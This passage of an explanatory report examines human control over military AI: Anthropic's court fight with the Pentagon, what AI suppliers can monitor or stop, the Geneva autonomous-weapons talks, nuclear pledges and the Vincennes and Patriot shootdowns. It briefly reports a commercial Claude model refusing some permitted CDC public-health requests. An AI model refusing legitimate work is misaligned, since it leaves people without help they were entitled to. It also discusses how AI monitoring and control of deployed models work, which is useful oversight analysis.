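That objection is less convincing against limits that both sides agree on before the work starts. The Pentagon could have bought another model, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. An aircraft manufacturer does not take control of an air force by warning pilots not to exceed a certain speed. Anthropic's limit on weapons was a similar warning, and the Pentagon could have answered it with test results. The limit on surveillance is harder to defend because it restricted what a government could do within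 the law. But requiring only that uses be lawful is a weak safeguard when the law sets no minimum of human control.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

One case went to a federal district court in California. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily blocked the designation and the two directives of 27 February but did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The other case went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation. The judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology during an active war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

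In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin sided with Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and that it had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in her court concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

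On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, by two votes to one. Its case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. The majority held that the definition covers any person who manipulates a product to deny its functions, even without a bad motive, because the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that the company's campaigning on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

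Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop deception and sabotage, not a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes much the same criticism in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

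On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

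A victory might come too late to put Claude back on the Pentagon's networks. In September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

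Judge Lin decided how the government may treat a supplier that criticises it, and the D.C. Circuit decided what counts as a supply chain risk. Neither court set a standard for human oversight, and neither had to decide whether Claude can safely guide a weapon or whether a person must approve an attack. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon could still buy from companies that ask for fewer restrictions.

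The D.C. Circuit's ruling may still affect oversight indirectly, by discouraging suppliers from keeping any control over their models. The majority was concerned that Anthropic could deny the Pentagon some of Claude's functions. OpenAI, which can update its classifiers while the military is using its models, has more power to do that than Anthropic did. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement and has shown no sign of treating it as a risk. But a company deciding whether to insist on its own safety systems now has to consider that the Pentagon might later object to them.

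### What a supplier can see, refuse or stop

A ban in a contract protects people only if somebody can find out when the customer breaks it. The companies' stated red lines are nearly the same, but the companies differ more in whether anyone could detect a violation.

| Company | What it can see | What it can refuse | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Gov) | No prompts and no direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model | Two uses, by contract only | Nothing once the model is running, though it can decline to supply the next version |
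| OpenAI | Whatever passes through its safety systems, and what its cleared staff observe | Requests that its models or classifiers block | The contract, if the Pentagon violates it |
| Google | Not public | Reportedly little, since the government can ask it to change safety settings | Reportedly no lawful use |

The entries for Anthropic are based on evidence that the government did not dispute in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that once the company hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot access, change or shut down the model. The entries for OpenAI are based mostly on the company's own account, and those for Google on press reports. xAI, which also has a classified agreement, has disclosed even less.

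Anthropic therefore had the firmest ban but could not tell whether anyone was breaking it. When a reporter asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an air strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI has a weaker ban but can see more of how the military uses its models. The Pentagon has shown that it does not want a company with both Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's access, which would be a stronger check than either company.

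Building refusals into the model is the only method that works without anyone monitoring its use, but it is crude. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. A model cannot easily distinguish a public health expert from someone planning a biological attack, and it would have as much trouble distinguishing a careful targeting officer from a careless one. The armed forces have a fair reason to want fewer of these refusals, but removing them also removes a check that does not depend on the customer's cooperation.

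Ending the contract is also a poor remedy. A supplier would have to learn of a violation on a secret network and then prove it without revealing classified information. It would also be withdrawing a tool that troops might be relying on at that moment, something the Pentagon accused Anthropic of being willing to do.

Most of the checking therefore falls to the Pentagon. Before it puts a new version of Claude into service, its staff and outside cloud providers test how the model responds to realistic requests. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Claude Gov also records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitoring system that produces them cannot block anything. An official with the right clearance and no part in the operations, such as the Pentagon's inspector general, could examine the highest scores each month and report the totals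 to Congress. That arrangement would give the company no say over any mission, but it would let someone outside the chain of command know whether the military was keeping to the contract.

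## What states have agreed with one another

Under national rules, each government decides how much human involvement is enough for its own weapons. Since 2014, states have been trying in Geneva to agree on a common answer. Much of the argument has been about the phrase "meaningful human control", which came from a small British campaign group.

### Meaningful human control

In April 2013 Article 36, the group named after the provision on weapons reviews, examined British policy on autonomous weapons and urged the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The group later said that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, does not have such control. It wanted operators to know the target area and why the system had proposed a particular object as a target. It also wanted a person to start each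 attack and be accountable for the result.

The term "individual attacks" is difficult because it is unclear what counts as one attack. The British drone that hunts rocket launchers for an hour might destroy three of them. The commander started the attack by ordering the drone's launch if all three strikes count as one, but nobody started any of the attacks if each strike counts separately.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more exact account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility in which people control their actions if the process that produces those actions is their own and responds to reasons. For machines, the *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The *tracing*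 condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and effects, and who recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible.

Suppose the army launches the drone at noon and it finds a launcher at one o'clock. The commander had a reason to destroy launchers, but would have had reasons to hold back if a family had parked beside one, its crew had surrendered, or a ceasefire had begun at half past twelve. Software that recognises only the shape of a launcher will attack in all three cases, so the drone fails the tracking condition. It might meet the condition if it were used over a sealed-off stretch of desert and the commander could call it back by radio.

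The drone may also fail the tracing condition. The officer who drew the search area may never have seen the test results, while the engineer who ran the tests may not know there is a village in the area. Between them they know enough, but the condition requires one person who understands. Training the officer would solve that problem, but it wouldn't protect the family beside the launcher, because the drone would still be unable to refrain from attacking.

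Under this account, a person need not approve each attack, and approval alone is not enough. An officer who clears a hundred buildings in a shift makes the last decision on each, but may not understand why the software chose any of them. The account's weakness is that it sets no threshold. An artillery shell cannot be called back after a ceasefire either, yet few people think that gunners lack control of their guns. The difference is probably that a shell lands within a minute or so, before much can change, whereas all three of the commander's reasons could arise during the drone's hour.

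### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

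In 2023 the members asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant that diplomats would write the contents of an agreement before deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later counted 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to a transcript of preparations for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the 128 members agreed on a text in September 2026. The official date is Friday 4 September, but the meeting ended early on Saturday, after the chair had proposed stopping the clock on Friday evening.

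The agreed text begins with a working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. The chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, and that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on purpose (UN transcript). A drone that can choose its own targets is therefore an autonomous weapon under the Geneva definition even if the military intends an operator to choose them, whereas under the Pentagon's directive that intention may exempt the drone from senior review.

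The two definitions treat groups of targets in the same way. The Geneva definition excludes a weapon fired at a particular formation that an officer has identified, but covers the drone, which looks for any launcher of one model.

### What the draft rules require of people

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December that year, set out in detail what people would have to do. Its general standard was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", close to the British phrase. States should meet it through measures that included the following:

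- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that the weapon can carry out by itself.
- Keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person's intervention, including through learning during use.
- Make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself.
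- Test it in realistic simulations, train commanders and operators in what it can and cannot do, and give them controls that they can understand.
- Take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible".

The launcher-hunting drone already has most of these limits and would need only a cap on its attacks and a way to shut down. Because of the "and/or", a timer could be enough, so the drone could comply without a radio link or anyone watching it. The draft gave no figures for area or duration.

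The cap on the number of attacks is the most useful of these measures because it limits the damage even when everyone has misjudged the software. On the road with ten tanks and 500 lorries, about half of the loitering munitions' attacks would hit lorries. A cap of four attacks would mean about two destroyed lorries, compared with about ten without a cap.

The draft's line on automation bias is much weaker. It includes no measure against the bias, and the draft is about machines that attack without human approval. A commander might trust such a machine too much before launch, and training could help with that. But automation bias is most dangerous when a person approves a computer's proposals all day, and the draft does not cover software that only proposes targets.

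Most of the other measures are steps that states "should" take. The firm prohibitions mainly repeat existing law, such as the ban on attacking civilians. One prohibition could still be valuable because it forbids using an autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. A commander who had never seen how the drone performed near farm traffic would struggle to show that its effects could be anticipated and limited.

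### The cuts of the final week

The December draft also included a paragraph directing states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair deleted it on 3 September 2026. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had, according to the transcript of the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis for going further and warned against further cuts.

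More cuts followed within two days. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to provisions with wide support. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also measures compliance against humanitarian law alone, whereas earlier versions included all international law. This leaves out human rights law, which would matter most if police acquired these weapons.

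Some of these losses are easier to defend than others. The chair acknowledged that several delegations did not regard the deleted technical terms as agreed concepts in the law of war. Because neural networks are opaque, a strict rule on explainability might have banned most image recognition in weapons. Dropping predictability is harder to defend. A commander can anticipate a weapon's effects only if it behaves predictably, and engineers have to build in that predictability long before the commander receives the weapon.

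A change in word order may also matter. *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a Human Rights Watch statement made during the final session, asked the group to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". On the last day, Turkey's delegate referred to the standard as "control and human judgment", which leaves room to argue that software may do the controlling. Turkey added that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, and it joined the consensus on that understanding. Human Rights Watch still considers the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Austria complained of fundamental changes at the last minute but called the text a solid basis.

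### The two rules the Red Cross wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also supported the draft as a basis for negotiations, but wanted two additional rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, including any triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk serious violations, because a fighter may be wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

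The second rule would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, location or purpose, and they can quickly lose that status. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and is back in ordinary service by the time the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts contained a version of this restriction.

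The launcher-hunting drone could satisfy both rules, since a rocket launcher is military by nature. The rules would bar autonomous weapons from attacking the warehouse, because it is a target only while it holds weapons. An army could still bomb the warehouse if a person selected it as the target.

These rules are easier to apply than "context-appropriate" control, because an inspector can check whether a weapon's list of targets includes people. Their military drawback is that an army could not use autonomous weapons against infantry, even with no civilians nearby. The rules also would not protect everyone near a lawful target, such as patients in a clinic beside a tank.

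### Who wants a treaty

The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Both argue that existing law is enough. That law applies to these weapons, but it doesn't limit how long a machine may search for targets alone, and a treaty could settle questions like this.

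China's position is harder to classify. It supports developing rules within the CCW and wanted a new mandate that everyone could accept. In a 2022 working paper, it called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves. If the ban applies only to weapons with all five features, it would cover almost nothing that an army would want, and any weapon with an off switch would be exempt.

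Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. They proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year's work, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026).

Counts of the states that support negotiations vary because they measure different things. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Of these, 70 were members of the CCW, about 55% of its membership, which is enough to win a vote but not to reach consensus. During the November conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published the headline *98 States support a legally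 binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

The broadest agreement came in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October 2026, when 163 countries voted for a resolution calling on the CCW to advance to negotiations, with five against and nine abstaining (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The five were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. But the resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be legally binding, so a government could vote for it without wanting a treaty.

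### Two more years

Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee at the CCW's November 2026 review conference in Geneva, had proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028. The United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the proposal. On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and left open whether it will be binding (Jurist). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel among the countries whose opposition weakened the agreement.

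Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate at least directs the group towards an instrument, whereas the old one required only elements of one. But the states that oppose a treaty can block one in 2028 as easily as they did in 2026, and by then they will have had two more years to build and sell the weapons.

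Supporters could negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then adopt the Red Cross rules without American or Russian consent. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine or cluster munitions treaties, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably also begin without several of the states that make such weapons.

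### Declarations outside Geneva

The United States has promoted a non-binding alternative, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which more than 50 states have endorsed. It covers military AI in general, including the warehouse software that the Geneva draft leaves out. Under it, endorsing states should have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias, and be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed it, and it has no procedure for checking whether endorsing states comply.

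A separate series of summits on military AI has produced texts with a similar status. China and the United States both supported the call to action from The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the blueprint from Seoul in 2024. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the text, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

### Nuclear launch

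States have gone furthest on nuclear weapons, where some nuclear-armed states have promised that humans will control the decision to use them. In a 2022 paper for a review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France pledged to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

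States agreed to the two nuclear promises more easily than to rules on drones because the promises required them to give up little, since no president wants a computer to start a nuclear war. Rules on drones are harder to agree on because many generals want a drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio. Both promises are political statements, and Russia joined neither, though the Senate draft of the American defence bill would have turned a similar rule into US law.

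The 2022 pledge is broader than the 2024 one because it includes "informing" a decision. One example of informing a decision is from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system showed five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and ground radar had not confirmed any. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches.

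Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he had no authority to launch anything. A government could give that job to software and still keep the 2024 promise, as long as a person made the final decision. That person might then have only a few minutes to decide and nothing to go on but a screen reporting an attack with 99% confidence. The 2022 wording arguably requires a person in Petrov's role, but an officer who passes on the computer's assessment without checking it could also count as "involvement".

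AI might improve nuclear warning systems. A better image classifier could perhaps have recognised the sunlight that caused the Soviet false alarm in 1983, and fewer false alarms would make everyone safer. But engineers have no recordings of a real large-scale nuclear attack to train or test such a system on. They have to use simulations and missile tests, so a high confidence score would mainly show that the signals resembled what engineers expected an attack to look like.

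Like the Senate draft, the 2024 pledge also does not stop software from drawing up the strikes that a president chooses from. A launch crew's role can shrink too. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes Perimeter, a Soviet system under which a few officers in a bunker could order retaliation if their leaders had given advance permission, communications had failed and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. The officers were still in the loop, but they depended on the system for almost all their information.

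Neither statement provides for inspections. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not whether an officer in a warning centre still examines the radar data or has begun to rely on a summary.

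## Two air defence failures

Armed forces seldom let outsiders see how weapon crews behave when they have only minutes or seconds to decide. Official inquiries into shootdowns in 1988 and 2003 are exceptions, because investigators could compare recorded data with the crews' accounts of what they saw. The weapons protected a warship and ground troops against fast attacks, and the Pentagon's directive now often exempts this kind of use from senior review.

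### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once by radar and guides missiles to them. Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so the crew had to identify them. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the seven minutes from the ship's data tapes. Times are local, and distances are in nautical miles.

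| Time | What Aegis recorded | What people believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | A new aircraft 47 miles away, sending a civilian code | The crew label it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same civilian code | A sailor reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 28 miles, about 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles; one officer suggests an airliner |
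| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire while warnings continue |
| 10:23 | 15 miles, about 11,000 feet and climbing | Crew members report a descent; the captain decides to fire |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The missiles leave the ship and hit at 13,500 feet |

The crew's belief that the plane was an F-14 began with a radio code. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The sailor responsible for identification selected the airliner on his console as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. But the device that sent his queries did not follow the plane automatically, so it was still listening for replies from around the airport. A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried the signal to the ship. The crew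 associated that code with Iranian F-14s. The sailor had also checked an airline timetable, but Flight 655 was 27 minutes late.

Someone then added the label "F-14" to the aircraft on the large screens that the commanders were watching. Those screens could not show altitude. Officers had to read it off a small console display, and the captain, Will Rogers, usually left that to operators he considered better trained for it. When the plane was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting, and eventually shouting, that it was losing height. His own display would have shown it climbing steadily. The captain's air defence adviser passed the report on without checking the display directly in front of him.

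Navy medical specialists suggested the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already expect. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend, and an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the American frigate Stark the year before. The inquiry also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer called out the shrinking distance and his listeners took it for altitude. Several crew members later remembered the plane at 7,800 feet. According to the tapes, it fell to that height 33 seconds after the missile hit.

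Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had settled the decision, because a plane at 13,000 feet could still attack and this one had not answered repeated warnings. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the report "may have been pivotal". Crist's view seems more convincing. Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles, against his adviser's recommendation, because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. He might have waited again if someone had told him that the plane was climbing.

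Fogarty judged that Aegis had performed excellently and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The data were correct, but the equipment made them easy to miss or misread. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the query device follow the selected aircraft. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

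### The Patriot shootdowns

Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, American operators made the opposite mistake. They were using Patriot, a ground-based army system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on it since the late 1970s. He explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an operator in semi-automatic mode must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it. These modes put the operator "in the loop" and "on the loop" respectively.

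The engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been an enemy warhead, whereas Patriot faced a few Iraqi missiles among many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly plane, so even a one-in-a-million error could be expected more than once.

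On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Patriot system's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the system's criteria for such missiles were based on models from all over the world instead of the threat from Iraq, which made them so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

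A reply from the plane's transponder would have prevented the shot. The battery queried the Tornado in an encrypted mode, but the plane's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, unknown to its crew. The battery could not use a simpler, unencrypted mode because nobody had loaded the codes. The unit's main communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the operators relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery and had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. They saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and received no friendly reply.

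According to the ministry, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different parts of the engagement, but even a minute left little time to find missing information by radio. The British inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting might have prevented the shootdown. The British account describes the crew launching the missile but does not specify the operating mode. The Defense Science Board calls Patriot's operating procedures during the war "largely automatic", and Hawley links both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode.

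In April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White in his US Navy F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names him as one of the victims. This time the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for the missile and found White's plane instead. Hawley thinks the launch crew probably did not know they had shot at an aircraft.

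### Training crews to trust the system

The Patriot crews acted much as the Army had trained them to. The British inquiry found that the Army taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising general types of threat, not the specific threat from Iraq, and had little practice in spotting false alarms. An American board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training courses did not include this warning. Hawley had described the dangers of relying on automation in air defence in an unpublished 1992 paper.

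The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into transponder failures and closer coordination over airspace use. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should exchange a test signal with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit should warn its crew of any transponder failure. In May 2004 the ministry reported that it was carrying out these recommendations.

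The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to fix the encrypted identification system and was "puzzled" that nobody had done so after failures in many training exercises. It also called for better links between air defence systems and for more operator control over Patriot, which would require new software, displays and training.

The Army changed the software and tried out a new command post that would give decision-makers a broader view of the sky. During an operational test of these changes, crews still made errors like those in Iraq. By 2017, instructors were teaching operators to question the computer's classifications, and commanders had more oversight of each decision to fire. But according to Hawley, training was hardly any longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events didn't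 follow the script.

### Why another approval would not have helped

The crew of the Vincennes overrode correct data, mostly without looking at it, while the Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification. An order to trust the machine's figures might have saved the Airbus, but the Patriot crews were already following that kind of order. They might not have shot down the Tornado if they had been advised to be sceptical, though the same advice would not have made the adviser on the Vincennes read his altitude display. The Patriot crews made the kind of mistake that researchers study in experiments on automation bias.

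Requiring one more person to approve the shot may not solve either problem. The Vincennes already had such a step. At 10:21 the crew asked the regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, to agree to their plan to fire. Less agreed on condition that they warned the plane first. His headquarters had no usable live data link to the ship, so it could not check the identification or the altitude. The approval therefore depended on the crew's mistaken report that the aircraft was an F-14.

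The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was tracking the same plane and judged that it was not a threat. His decision was easier because the plane was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gun battle. Two members of his crew recalled identifying the plane as a passenger flight and telling the ship's tactical officer, who did not recall hearing them. Any link between those two sailors and Rogers would have been more useful than requiring another approval.

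After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, the Army had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before the system could fire. White was killed while that arrangement was in place. The extra step delayed the launch until a person gave an order, but the officer who gave it either did not know or had forgotten that the order would make the system fire. A second operator in the crew that shot down the Tornado would have done no better, because they would have had the same training and seen the same missile symbol and the same missing reply.

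An approver with separate evidence might have prevented the shootdowns. After the second one, the US Air Force required its own controllers to authorise every Patriot shot, a rule still in force in 2017. Controllers can draw on flight plans and other radars, which may help them recognise a friendly plane. But no more ballistic missiles arrived during the campaign, so the rule was not tested against them then. Hawley considers it impractical against ballistic missiles because there is often too little time to ask for authorisation. All nine earlier attempts to intercept Iraqi missiles had succeeded or probably succeeded, and a rule that prevented the two accidents might have let some of those missiles through.

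### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the people operating an automated system can protect the technology in a similar way. When the system fails, they take the moral and legal blame even though they had limited control over what it did, and the system's reputation survives.

Madeleine Clare Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues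 that focusing on their last few actions hid the decisions that had led to them.

The press treated the crew of the Vincennes similarly. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that the sailors were to blame, not Aegis. But their superiors did not punish them. Crist censured the air defence adviser by letter, and Carlucci had the letter withdrawn after Crowe argued that the adviser was not culpable and that publicity would defeat the purpose of a private letter. Crowe held Iran principally responsible, for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. His own first public account had, for a time, put much of the blame on the dead pilot's flying. It overstated the plane's speed and wrongly described it as diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

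The adviser also had more control than Elish's theory assumes. He had little time, but the correct altitude was in front of him and he could have checked it with a glance. Still, the captain had rearranged the crew so that the adviser was responsible for radio reports to headquarters as well as for assessing the aircraft. Fogarty found that this reduced the adviser's ability to judge independently. Criticism of the adviser was fair as long as it also covered this arrangement.

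The tactical director in the F/A-18 case fits the theory better. The officer gave what seemed to be a preparatory order, but the automatic mode turned it into an attack. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and a case of hindsight bias, since the crews had acted as their training and commanders encouraged them to.

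The British inquiry spread responsibility for the Tornado shootdown much more widely. It found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement, and it listed eight contributory factors, from the missile criteria to the planning of flight routes. The junior defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". Hawley likewise traces both shootdowns to decisions that designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. This account is probably the most accurate, and it protects operators from unfair blame, but it leaves no particular person to answer for the three deaths.

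## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

The Israeli officers who reviewed proposed bombing targets in Gaza after October 2023 were under pressure to work quickly, mostly from their own army. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries had to decide quickly because they thought something was flying at them. The Israeli officers seldom had that reason to hurry, since many of the people on their lists were at home with their families.

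The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. By February 2026, Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians, had recorded more than 72,000 deaths (Ben Daniel, 2026, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*). Nobody outside the Israeli military knows how many of those deaths followed a recommendation from software. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when or where the army used its digital tools.

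### What Lavender and Gospel do

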